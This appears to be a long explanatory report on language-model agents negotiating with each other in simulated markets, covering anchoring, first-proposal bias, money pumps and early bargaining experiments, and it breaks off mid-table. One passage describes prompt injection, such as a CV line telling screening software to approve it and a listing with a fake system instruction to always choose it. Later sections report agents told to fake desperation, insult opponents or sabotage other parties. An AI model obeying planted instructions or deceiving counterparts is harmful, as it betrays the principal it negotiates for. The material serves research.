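# Language-model agents exploiting one another in simulated markets and negotiations

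## How two AI agents bargain, and when one has exploited the other

A language-model agent is a language model with a goal, some private information and the power to send messages and make deals for a person or firm, called its principal. Since 2024, economists and computer scientists have had such agents trade with one another in simulations, in pairs or in whole markets, to find out how well they bargain and what mistakes they make. Some companies already use them for real contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small purchases with thousands of suppliers.

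One agent exploits another when it gains at the other's expense through a systematic error in how the other makes decisions. Gains from luck or from having a better alternative elsewhere don't count. If an agent makes the same mistake in every negotiation, the other side can profit from it every time. Researchers want to know whether repeated dealing removes such errors or only reveals them. To find out, they first need a way to tell an error from an ordinary bad result.

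### How the experiments work

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra play a very simple bargaining game, one as seller and the other as buyer. Each copy's prompt gave its role, its aim and a private price limit, which was the lowest price the seller could accept or the highest the buyer could pay. In the basic version, neither side knew the other's limit. The seller made the first offer, and the two then took turns. Before each message, an agent wrote out its strategy in parentheses, which the software deleted before passing the rest to the opponent. The remaining message had to be an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a rejection or an end to the conversation.

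In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) let their agents chat freely, but an agent had to issue a structured command (a "tool call") to propose a price, and another to accept or reject one. Only offers made this way were binding. Talks ended when one side accepted or quit, or after ten rounds. This format solves a problem with ordinary conversation, where it is hard to tell whether "I've seen these go for $45" is a bid, a hint or small talk, and nobody can work out who won without a rule for reading offers.

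Liang and Xu used a third method. Their agents wrote messages alongside formal offers, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each finished conversation and extracted the quantity and payment. The researchers checked 300 of these extractions with a model from a different company. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal, but the check revealed a contract that listed the price per unit as the total payment. A wider search found four such contracts, which the researchers corrected. Without the correction, each seller would have appeared to be selling its goods for almost nothing.

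Researchers run each negotiation until it ends in a deal or an impasse, then repeat it, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and the same prompt can produce a good bargain on one run and a terrible one on the next. Deng and colleagues ran ten conversations for each of 100 combinations of buyer's and seller's limits. Liang and Xu ran each condition 15 times per model. Bergemann and colleagues had five models play both roles against every model, themselves included, over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. This repetition lets researchers distinguish a model's usual behavior from chance results. "Repeated" here means only that the negotiation is run again, and the models can't learn between runs because they have no memory of earlier ones.

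### Who gains what from a deal

Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $60 to the buyer. These are their reservation prices, the least the seller can accept and the most the buyer can pay without a loss. The $20 difference is the surplus, which the buyer and seller divide by agreeing on a price.

| Outcome | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
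| Deal at $50 | $10 | $10 | 50% |
| Deal at $56 | $16 | $4 | 80% |
| Deal at $65 | $25 | −$5 | outside the range |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | none to divide |

Any price from $40 to $60 leaves neither side worse off than walking away. At $65, the buyer loses $5 and the seller gains $25. The total gain is still $20, because the price only moves money from one side to the other, so a researcher who looked only at the total would see a perfectly efficient trade. Bergemann and colleagues' formal definition gives the losing side a score of minus infinity for a deal like this, which treats the deal as forbidden rather than as an ordinary loss.

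Sometimes there is no surplus. If the buyer valued the item at $35, any price would hurt at least one party, so the right result would be no deal. A third of the listings in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament were like this, so an agent that closed every deal it could would have done badly.

### Three standards for a bad result

The simplest standard is that a deal should leave an agent at least as well off as no deal, which economists call individual rationality. The buyer's deal at $65 fails this standard because the buyer would have been $5 better off refusing, however the conversation had gone. The standard can be applied using only the price and the agent's own limit, without a theory of good bargaining.

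How often agents accept deals that leave them worse off depends a lot on the task. Liang and Xu found loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models they tested, 0.6% between mid-tier models, and none between the strongest. Arithmetic errors may explain some of the 19.2%, since the buyer had to estimate its sales from a demand forecast to tell whether a contract would lose money. Bergemann and colleagues' agents only had to compare two numbers, and the prompt gave them steps for doing so. When a good deal was possible in that study, every model broke its own limit less than 1% of the time.

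The wording of the prompt also affects whether agents keep to their price limits. In early trials, Deng and colleagues saw agents treat the minimum acceptable price as a target and compromise on it. They then stressed in the instructions that the limit was absolute, and breaches became very rare. A loss-making deal is always a failure for the principal, but whoever wrote the prompt may be partly at fault.

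One of Bergemann and colleagues' results comes close to exploitation in the strict sense, because the seller repeatedly made an error that depended on who the buyer was and benefited that buyer. On the listings where no good deal was possible, GPT-4.1 as seller accepted a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its average across all five buyers was 2.3%, one-fifth of 11.5%, so it sold at a loss only to o3, which almost never broke its own limit.

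Another way to catch an error is to show that irrelevant information moved the price. This takes a comparison: the same item and the same limits, with and without the irrelevant detail. If the price changes, something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows what the right price was. (A trader could in principle buy from such an agent at one price and sell back to it at another, again and again, which economists call a money pump.)

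*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared negotiations with different opening prices. One item was an apartment, with a target price of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer. Under ordinary instructions, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two agents settled at $2,150. When instructed to open above its target, the seller started at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450.

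I would be wrong to call every such shift an error, because an asking price is not always irrelevant.

A high opening price can signal that the seller has high costs, so a sensible buyer would give it some weight. Takenami and colleagues also ran a version in which the buyer's prompt disclosed the seller's tactic, which should make the opening price much less informative. Prices fell, but not to their original level. This is better evidence that the buyer is making an error, but it isn't conclusive, because a seller told to open high may also concede more slowly. Part of the higher price could come from the seller's tougher bargaining rather than the buyer's suggestibility.

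The same experiment shows how easily the standards get mixed up. Many of the buyers' scores were below zero, but this doesn't prove that they took deals worse than no deal, because the researchers calculated the limits only for scoring and never showed them to the agents. The buyer who paid $2,450 for the apartment unknowingly exceeded the $2,244 limit set by the researchers' formula.

The remaining standard compares an agent's result with a benchmark, either what theory predicts or what a rival model got in the same position. This comparison is much weaker evidence of a mistake. In the deal at $56, the seller got 80% of the surplus, but that doesn't show that the seller took advantage of the buyer. The buyer is still $4 better off than with no deal, and nothing in the price shows that an irrelevant detail influenced it.

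In fact two perfectly rational players could arrive at $56. Deng and colleagues use a result that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, for a seller who moves first and two sides who know each other's limits:

p = c + (v − c) × (1 − δ_b) / (1 − δ_s δ_b)

Here p is the price, c the seller's cost and v the buyer's value. The two δ terms are the seller's and buyer's discount factors, meaning the fraction of a deal's worth that each keeps after one more round of delay. If the seller keeps 90% per round and the buyer about 71%, the formula gives a price of $56. The buyer does worse because it loses more by waiting, and it would gain nothing by holding out. If both keep only 50%, the seller still gets two-thirds of the surplus, at a price of $53.33, because it moves first. The price approaches $50, the midpoint that Deng and colleagues call the fair price, only as both become perfectly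 patient.

Patience has a large effect in practice too. Liang and Xu told each agent the other's discount factor, and the discount factors explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design accounted for. The model's capability, the buyer's type and the choice of first proposer explained the other 10%. Outside alternatives can have a similar effect. If the seller in the example had another customer waiting at $55, it should refuse anything lower, and a deal at $56 would gain it only $1 over that alternative. Liang and Xu set the value of walking away to zero for both sides to keep this effect out of their results.

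A lopsided split also doesn't show that the loser was the weaker model. When o3 bargained against itself in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the seller took about 68% of the surplus and the buyer 32%, while DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly against itself. The o3 buyer may have made mistakes, but it can't have been less capable than its opponent. Sometimes a shortfall benefits nobody. Liang and Xu's agents bargained for 2.98 rounds on average, where theory predicted 1.25, and neither side gained the value lost to delay.

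### Anchoring, first-proposal bias and prompt injection

Anchoring is the pull of an opening number on later offers and the final price, beyond the effect of any information the number carries. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), sellers opened talks over a camera at either $550 or $520, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. The effect also appears in markets where both buyers and sellers post standing offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) points out that a seller in such a market has an obvious reason to follow another seller's quote, because it has to beat that quote to make a sale. Buyers don't have to beat it, but their opening offers still clustered around the first quote. Whether this is an error depends on how much a reasonable buyer should have learned from that quote, which is why the controlled comparisons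 matter.

First-proposal bias means accepting the first acceptable offer without waiting to compare others. Suppose a buyer who values an item at $60 accepts an offer of $56 just before another seller offers $48. The buyer gains $4 but could have gained $12. The first standard misses this problem because the deal is still better than no deal. The sign of the bias is that the order of arrival, which is unrelated to value, decided the purchase. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found that agents shopping for customers in a simulated market chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time. Taking the first decent offer can be sensible when waiting has drawbacks, but the customer's score in that simulation counted only value and price, with no penalty for delay. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, uses this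 bias as an entry test, because the choices of an agent that takes whatever comes first reveal nothing about its preferences.

Prompt injection is text in a message or listing that the receiving model treats as an instruction instead of as information. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. This can work because the model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process gives the employer's sentences authority over the applicant's. Database software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no equivalent separation. Labelling outside text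 as untrusted helps, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) it does not create a hard security boundary. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) changed the models themselves, and two small models with separate streams for different kinds of input resisted attacks better on nearly every benchmark.

A bargaining agent can't easily avoid prompt injection, because it has to read what the other side writes. Bansal and colleagues tested both injections and ordinary lies in their market. A restaurant that invents a Michelin listing is lying, while one whose description includes a fake system instruction to always choose it is trying to replace the customer's instructions with its own. The opportunity for injection depends on the experiment. Deng and colleagues' five permitted messages leave almost no room for it. Bergemann and colleagues use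 commands to make clear which offers are binding, but the model still receives the accompanying chat in the same stream as its principal's instructions.

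## Why competition might remove exploitable errors, and what it did for human traders

One reason to expect exploitable errors to disappear from competitive markets is that a trader who keeps losing money on the same mistake must either change or eventually run out of money.

### The money pump

The clearest case is a trader with circular preferences. Suppose she owns a guitar and has $100. She would rather have a bicycle than the guitar, a camera than the bicycle, and the guitar than the camera, and she will pay $1 for each swap. A dealer who owns the bicycle and the camera offers her the swaps in order.

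| Swap | She now holds | Her cash | Dealer's gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Guitar | $100 | $0 |
| Guitar for bicycle | Bicycle | $99 | $1 |
| Bicycle for camera | Camera | $98 | $2 |
| Camera for guitar | Guitar | $97 | $3 |

After three swaps they both own the same goods as before, but the dealer has $3 of her money. After 33 such rounds she has the guitar and $1, and she spends her last dollar on the hundredth swap. Each trade looked like an improvement to her. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short philosophy book, opens with a similar story about a dean who shows a new professor three contracts. The book uses such money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty.

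A trader who knows that all three offers are coming can reason backwards to avoid being exploited. She knows that if she ever holds the camera, she will pay to get the guitar back. So when the dealer offers the camera for the bicycle, she is really choosing between keeping the bicycle and paying $2 more to end up with the guitar. She prefers the bicycle, so she refuses the camera, having paid $1 for something she wanted. But this works only if she knows the dealer's plan and if a refusal ends the dealing.

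### What the argument depends on

Ordinary shoppers seldom meet a dealer like the one in this story, who knows about the circular preferences, owns the right goods and has time for a hundred swaps. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, say that people usually encounter open money pumps only in confidence tricks. They suspect that simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, protect people more than consistent preferences do. A person can therefore keep an exploitable error for life without losing much money to it.

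Another agent, however, may be able to find and use an error that no human could. Suppose one phrasing of an opening message lowers the price by $1 on average, and prices have a standard deviation of $10. By the usual statistical standards, a buyer would need about 3,100 negotiations, half with the phrase and half without, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Someone who haggled once a week would need 60 years. Bergemann and colleagues ran almost five times that many negotiations for a single tournament.

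Some errors also appear only against particular opponents. A test without o3, for example, would have missed GPT-4.1's loss-making sales. Machines can also use familiar tactics more persistently than people do. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Green and Plunkett, who in 2022 trained bargaining agents on records of past eBay deals. Their agents did better than humans by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer, which anyone could have done but most people evidently didn't.

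The loser also has to notice the loss. Loomes and colleagues suggest that traders in repeated markets correct only the errors that have caused them a loss. They work this out for second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Say a bidder values a mug at $10 but mistakenly bids $15. If the next bid is $12, she wins, loses $2 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the next bid is $8, she wins and gains $2, just as she would have with a bid of $10. If somebody else bids $18, she doesn't win and pays nothing. Her error is the same size in all three cases, but only the first gives her a reason to correct it.

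Traders can also learn from missed gains, if they see them. A bidder who offered too little for the mug and then learns that it sold for less than she thought it was worth can raise her next bid. But an agent that buys at $56 and never looks at the $48 offer behind it doesn't learn that it could have paid less, so its own records show a successful purchase.

A losing trader that never learns could still go broke, or its principal could replace it. Either outcome requires enough encounters, and losses that are large compared with the trader's other earnings. A buyer that gains $4 on each of 49 purchases and loses $5 on the fiftieth still averages a gain of $3.82 per purchase. It can keep making the same mistake indefinitely, and its principal may never look into the fiftieth deal.

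### What experience taught human traders

Laboratory experiments come closest to a money pump when they exploit an error called preference reversal. Researchers offer people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet when asked to pick, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $11 and the safer bet at $8 but would rather have the safer bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $11, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $8, leaving her with no bet and $3 less than she started with.

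Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through losing cycles of trades whenever their choices between bets contradicted the prices they put on them. According to a summary by Loomes and colleagues, the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. This strongly supports the idea that losses remove errors, but the experimenters had set up the necessary conditions. They knew the error in advance, forced the trades, and took the money within minutes of the mistake.

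Later experiments make it less clear what people learn from being money-pumped. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson extended to hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because people lowered their prices for the long shots. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar results by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. Participants also gave lower prices afterwards for unlikely prizes outside the original task. Loomes and colleagues, who report these results, rightly treat them as learning, but people may have learned a rough rule, "don't pay much for long shots", which a warning can teach as well as a loss can.

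Loomes and colleagues had people trade in repeated markets where nobody was arranging cycles of losing trades. They compared preference reversal with another well-known error, the gap between the price people demand for something they own and the price they would pay to get it. The gap shrank with repetition, but preference reversal did not, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that markets make people consistent.

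An error may shrink because traders are copying the last price they saw, rather than because they have found their true values. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler showed this in 2001 with coffee mugs, in another experiment that Loomes and colleagues describe. In ten-person auctions where the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, buyers offered more over time and sellers asked for less, so the gap between them closed. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it instead, buyers offered less, sellers asked for more, and the gap grew. The pricing rule doesn't change what a mug is worth to its owner, so the first version alone would have misleadingly suggested that experience removes the error.

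This drift toward earlier prices looks a lot like anchoring and suggests that repeated markets can reinforce anchoring as well as correct it. Loomes and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which arbitrary numbers still influenced what people said goods were worth after repeated market rounds.

The best evidence that experience helps comes from real traders. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. One test is to hand out two items at random and offer everyone a swap. About half the people should receive the item they like less and trade it, but far fewer usually do. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) studied people in two working marketplaces, including one for sports cards, and found that the effect faded with market experience and was absent among the most experienced dealers.

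People without the endowment effect may make better dealers and stay in business longer. List tested for this and concluded that experience itself played a significant part in reducing the effect. In a second paper, List (2011) gave people market experience instead of letting them choose whether to get it, and that experience alone was enough to eliminate the endowment effect. Bergemann and colleagues mention a similar pattern in a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, where experienced bargainers captured more of the surplus, but those bargainers had chosen how much to trade.

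Researchers also disagree about why experience helped. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* separates uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjectures that the latter matters most. If so, List's dealers may have learned that swaps are safe without becoming more consistent about anything else. Professionals still make other errors. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, List and Haigh (2005) gave students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade the Allais paradox, a classic pair of gambling choices. It tests whether people's preference between two gambles changes when the experimenter alters a part that both gambles share. Both groups showed this inconsistency in some of their choices.

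*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) provides the main human evidence on anchoring in negotiations. In its three experiments, whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, and that offer strongly predicted the final price. This was true face to face and by e-mail. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on something that pointed away from the first offer: the opponent's alternatives to a deal in one experiment, the opponent's reservation price in another, and the negotiator's own target in the third. None of this evidence involves repeated losses.

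The experiment with the negotiator's own target also suggests that at least part of the pull of an opening price is an error. If people moved toward the first offer only because it gave them information about the other side, thinking about their own goals shouldn't have cancelled the effect, since the offer would have been just as informative. Redirecting their attention was enough to remove the error, without anyone having to lose money first.

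### How mistaken traders can survive

Milton Friedman gave the classic statement of the selection argument in 1953. He wrote that speculators who push prices away from their proper level must, on average, buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and eventually disappear. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues built a model in which this doesn't have to happen.

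Their market has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend. One always costs 1. The price of the other depends on demand, including demand from "noise traders", who misjudge what it will sell for next period. Sophisticated investors know exactly how the noise traders are mistaken today, but they have to sell next period, when the noise traders may be even more pessimistic. An investor who buys a bargain can be forced to sell it at a still lower price, so the sophisticated investors limit their bets and the mispricing persists.

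The noise traders can even earn more than the investors who understand them. The expected difference in returns is

ρ − (1 + r)² × (ρ² + σ²) / (2γμσ²)

where ρ is the amount by which noise traders overestimate the next price on average, σ² is the variance of their errors, r is the dividend, γ measures how much investors dislike risk, and μ is the noise traders' share of the population. The leading ρ is there because optimists hold more of the risky asset and so collect more of the reward for holding it. The ρ² reflects the way their own buying drives up the price they pay. The σ² above the line is Friedman's point, that they tend to buy just when the price is high. But σ² is also below the line, because more erratic noise traders scare off more of the people who would bet against them.

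Moderately optimistic noise traders can earn more, on average, than sophisticated investors. For example, if σ = 0.1 and (1 + r)² / (2γμσ²) = 2, noise traders with no average bias earn 0.02 less than sophisticated investors. Those who overestimate the price by 0.1 earn 0.06 more, and those who overestimate it by 0.5 earn 0.02 less.

De Long and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. The noise traders take so much risk that they are worse off by any accurate measure of their own welfare, and a high average can hide a large chance of ending up poor and a tiny chance of enormous wealth. A companion paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, shows that traders who misjudge risk can come to hold a high share of all wealth with a probability close to one. That result assumes that their trading doesn't move prices, so it only partly answers whether such traders survive.

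Little of this applies directly to two agents haggling over a camera, where nobody earns a reward for holding a risky asset. The 1990 paper's analysis of imitation does carry over. Noise traders may survive if newcomers copy whichever strategy recently earned the most without allowing for its risk, but their influence shrinks if newcomers consider both returns and risk.

A firm choosing a bargaining agent could make the same mistake. For example, one agent might gain $6 in every negotiation, while another bluffs, gaining $10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The bluffer averages only $5, but two successes in three negotiations would give it $20, compared with $18 for the other agent. A firm that keeps whichever agent is ahead after three negotiations would therefore choose the bluffer half the time.

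### Four kinds of repetition

People usually remember losing money. A language model doesn't, unless someone saves a record of the loss and includes it in a later prompt or uses it to change the model. For language-model agents, "repeated interaction" can therefore mean four different things:

1. More turns in one conversation. The agent can read everything said so far, so it might notice halfway through that it is conceding too fast. Anything it works out is gone when the conversation ends.
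2. Repeated encounters with memory. The agent trades again, with the same partner or with others, and has a record of earlier results. The model itself stays the same. This is the closest match to what Chu and Chu's participants went through.
3. Designers revising their agents after seeing results. People read the transcripts and then rewrite the instructions or add checks. Deng and colleagues did this when they found agents compromising on their price limits.
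4. Training on outcomes. Researchers change the model's internal parameters so that behavior that scored well becomes more likely, as Bergemann and colleagues did with two small models that bargained against a fixed opponent.

Each of these can help the exploiter as easily as the victim. A longer conversation gives a pushy seller more chances to wear a buyer down, and an agent that remembers past deals can also remember which tricks worked. One kind of fix also doesn't imply another. For example, a designer can improve an agent by adding a rule against accepting the first offer, without the agent having learned anything from its losses.

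Replacing a model with a newer one is none of the four. Developers train new models on different data and for many purposes, most of them unrelated to bargaining. A newer model that no longer follows the opening price is useful to its principal, but it isn't evidence that competition removed the error, because the error may never have cost anyone money. The replacement would count as a designer's revision only if the developer had seen agents losing money this way and set out to fix it.

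## 2024: the first bargaining experiments between language models

In the bargaining experiments of 2024, agents could take several turns in a conversation, but nothing carried over from one negotiation to the next. Researchers mostly wanted to know whether language models could bargain at all. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, along with open models such as Llama 3. All of these are now far behind the best models, so their scores are only of historical interest, but later researchers have kept looking for the mistakes these tests revealed.

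### Three games in NegotiationArena

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built the platform NegotiationArena and had four models play three games on it. Each pair of models played each game 60 times in each order. As in Deng and colleagues' experiment, the software hid each agent's reasoning from its opponent. The agent that ended up with more won, and the win rate excluded ties and failed talks.

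In the resource exchange, one agent started with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each tried to maximize its total. Since X and Y counted equally toward the total, one agent could gain only what the other lost, and two careful agents would agree only to an even swap. In practice, one agent often lost units, usually the one that moved first. The table shows how often the agent moving second won.

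| Moving second | Against GPT-4 | Against Claude 2.1 | Against Claude 2 | Against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 76% | 69% | 74% |
| Claude 2.1 | 72% | – | 77% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 63% | 85% | – | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 40% | 23% | – |

Against Claude 2.1, GPT-4 lost 2.45 units on average when it moved first and gained 1.38 when it moved second. Bianchi and colleagues often found GPT-4 offering 10 X for 3 Y to "diversify", a trade that would lose it 7 units. An agent that valued variety might make that trade on purpose, and the goal was vague enough to allow this reading. But in another transcript, GPT-4 mistakenly judged a deal that left it with 29 units to be an improvement on the 30 it started with.

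The second game was a longer version of the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. Player 1 has $100 and must agree with player 2 on how to split it, or both get nothing. The classic version allows one offer, but here the agents had up to eight turns. Player 1 won between 77% and 100% of the decided games, depending on the models. The next table gives the average amount player 1 kept, counting failed talks as zero.

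| Player 1 | Against GPT-4 | Against Claude 2.1 | Against Claude 2 | Against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60.33 | $60.42 | $49.67 |
| Claude 2.1 | $61.22 | – | $67.83 | $61.27 |
| Claude 2 | $58.08 | $70.58 | – | $49.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | $54.50 | $60.00 | $59.25 | – |

The Claude models often opened by offering only $10, while the GPT models usually offered about $50 and so had less room to concede. GPT-4 did worst against GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the group. Talks with GPT models failed more often, and GPT-3.5 could also confuse its opponent. In one game, GPT-4 offered an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied that they should both put in $50, although it had no money. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and raised its offer to $60. After another confused reply from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 offered $70, which GPT-3.5 eventually accepted.

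GPT-3.5 gained $20 by misunderstanding the rules. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this kind of confusion deliberately. One transcript doesn't show how often this would work, but it's a good reason not to assume that a weaker opponent is easier to beat.

In the third game, a seller with a cost of 40 faced a buyer who valued the object at 60, the same limits as in this report's first example. Most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average and taking 95% of the surplus, while all four models got similar prices as sellers. In 20% of its games, GPT-3.5 misread its instructions and treated selling for exactly 40 as its goal.

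At 41 the seller still made a small profit. The researchers then swapped the limits, so that the object cost the seller 60 and was worth only 40 to the buyer. No price could suit both sides, yet the object sold for more than 40 every time, so the buyer always made a loss.

### Begging and insults

Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether an agent could gain by changing its manner. They used GPT-4 on both sides and gave player 1 ordinary instructions. Player 2 received ordinary instructions, an order to beg and fake desperation, or an order to be cunning and to insult and humiliate its opponent. They ran each game 80 times with each version of player 2's instructions.

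Faking desperation and insulting the other player both raised player 2's win rate in all three games. Faking desperation could improve an agent's payoff by 20%. The effect on wins was largest in the ultimatum game, where an ordinary player 2 never got more than half the money, while an insulting one won 82% of the decided games.

Insults didn't earn more money in that game, however. The insulting agent averaged about $49, much the same as the ordinary one, because more of its talks collapsed or ran out of time. The win rate leaves out failed talks, so an agent that got $65 in three-quarters of its games and nothing in the rest would have a perfect win rate but average about $49.

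Whether the begging agent exploited an error depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, a desperate player 2 should be willing to accept very little, so a player 1 that believed the story and wanted as much money as possible would have offered less. GPT-4 offered more, but its stated goal was only to negotiate a split, so its generosity may not have failed its principal. In the buying game, the seller was told to get the highest price. But a buyer who pleads that its "funds are so limited" is also making a claim about its price limit, and a sensible seller might lower the price if it believed the claim. This would make the tactic closer to lying than to emotional pressure.

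The experiment also can't separate an agent's tone from its offers. One insulting buyer mocked the seller's price and opened at 10, a quarter of the seller's cost. The low offer might have worked just as well without the mockery. A cleaner test would have sent player 1 identical offers in different tones. (A 2025 competition, which the next section covers, looked at the benefits of warmth.)

### Anchoring and other errors in GPT-4

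Bianchi and colleagues tested for anchoring by running 100 negotiations between two GPT-4 agents. They drew the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. The opening and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by either price gave the same order.

This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks. A seller with a high cost has good reason both to open high and to hold out for a high price, which would produce a correlation even if the buyer ignored the opening price. Testing for anchoring requires varying the opening price while keeping the limits the same, as Takenami and colleagues did in a later experiment.

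GPT-4's counteroffers point to a way the opening price could affect the result. They tended to be close to the average of the last two offers. If both agents followed this rule exactly, the price would settle at

p = (p₁ + 2p₂) / 3

where p₁ is the seller's opening price and p₂ the buyer's first counteroffer. For example, if the seller opens at 60 and the buyer offers 30, the next offers are 45, 37.50 and 41.25, and they close in on 40. If the seller opens at 75 and the buyer still offers 30, they close in on 45. The seller gets an extra 5 just by starting 15 higher. Real negotiations didn't follow the rule exactly, but an agent that comes close to it gives its opponent an obvious reason to open with an extreme number.

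In 11% of ordinary games, GPT-4 as the buyer also answered the seller's first price by offering more than the seller had asked. When the researchers raised the buyer's value to about ten times the seller's cost, this happened in 41% of games. The buyer could have accepted the asking price, so it had nothing to gain by offering more. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned to meet the other side in the middle and did so even when the middle was worse for it than the asking price.

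The researchers also multiplied every amount in the buying game by the same factor. This is like switching to a smaller currency unit and shouldn't change how the agents divide the surplus. But as the numbers grew, the price fell as a share of the buyer's money. In the ultimatum game, larger sums helped player 1, which kept almost 79% when the agents split $10 billion. People also rarely reject large sums in that game, so GPT-4 may have been copying human behavior.

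Another test suggests that GPT-4 had memorized part of the right answer. In the classic ultimatum game with 10 units to split, it accepted almost any offer above zero, which is the best choice in theory, and it sometimes named the game in its reasoning. Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn, so that player 2 made the last offer and player 1 had to accept it or get nothing. Accepting anything above zero was still the best choice, but GPT-4 now rejected low offers, and did so more often the less fair they were.

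### How close Gemini came to the theory

Deng and colleagues were more impressed by their Gemini agents, which had fairly simple instructions. When the buyer's value was above the seller's cost, the agents made a deal 91.8% of the time and achieved 92.7% of the possible gains from trade. When the value was below the cost, they made a deal about 5% of the time.

In a related theoretical model, even perfectly rational traders can achieve at most about 74% of the possible gains, because each side will sometimes risk losing a deal to get a better price. Deng and colleagues warn that the model and the experiment aren't directly comparable, because traders in the model know the odds of facing each type of opponent and the Gemini agents didn't. I'd add that beating the limit doesn't necessarily show skill, since agents that give in more easily will also close more deals.

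They measured how far prices strayed from the midpoint with the formula

bias = (p − c) / (v − c) − 1/2

where p is the price, c the seller's cost and v the buyer's value. A bias of zero means an even split, and a positive number favors the seller. With private limits and instructions to be patient, the average bias was 8.7%. In the example with limits of $40 and $60, that would be a price of about $51.74.

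To compare the agents with Rubinstein's formula, Deng and colleagues told each agent the other's limit. They held the seller's cost at $1,000 and varied the buyer's value from $1,000 to $2,900. The formula predicts that the seller's share of the surplus depends only on the two sides' patience, so it should not change as the surplus grows. The share was roughly steady once the buyer's value reached $2,000. It averaged 63% for agents told to be patient and 78% for agents seeking a quick deal, which would mean prices of $52.60 and $55.60 in the example.

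This matches the theory less closely than it seems to, because the researchers never gave the agents numerical discount factors. They calculated the factors afterwards from the prices, getting 0.59 for the patient agents and 0.28 for the impatient ones. Any steady seller's share between 50% and 100% would have fit some discount factor. The evidence for the theory is that the share stayed fairly constant and that impatience helped the side moving first, as Rubinstein's formula predicts. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the average bias for impatient agents fell to about zero, so the buyer's extra information roughly offset the seller's advantage.

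Some agents still made costly mistakes. One buyer with a limit of $1,100 accepted a price of $1,200 because it was "close to" the limit. In another conversation, a seller with a cost of $1,000 turned down $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer walked away. In all five conversations printed in the paper, the seller opened at $2,000 and then dropped to $1,500. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how common the pattern was, but a buyer that had seen it before could disregard the opening price.

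### Greed and sabotage among six agents

With more than two agents, one agent can also try to turn the others against each other. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023; NeurIPS 2024), six agents negotiated a building project. They had to settle five issues, such as the size of a government grant and the protection of local wildlife, with 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum total it could accept.

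After 24 turns, the company leading the project proposed a final deal. It succeeded if at least five parties got their minimum, including the company itself and the ministry providing the money. In some versions the researchers told one or two agents to be greedy, meaning that they should push for their own highest score while still wanting a deal. In others, one agent scored more if the talks failed, and its instructions were to isolate another party by backing deals that party would hate. These are the success rates with GPT-4 in every role:

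| Version of the game | Successful deals |
|---|---|
| All six agents willing to compromise | 81% |
| Two greedy agents that stood to benefit from the project | 65% |
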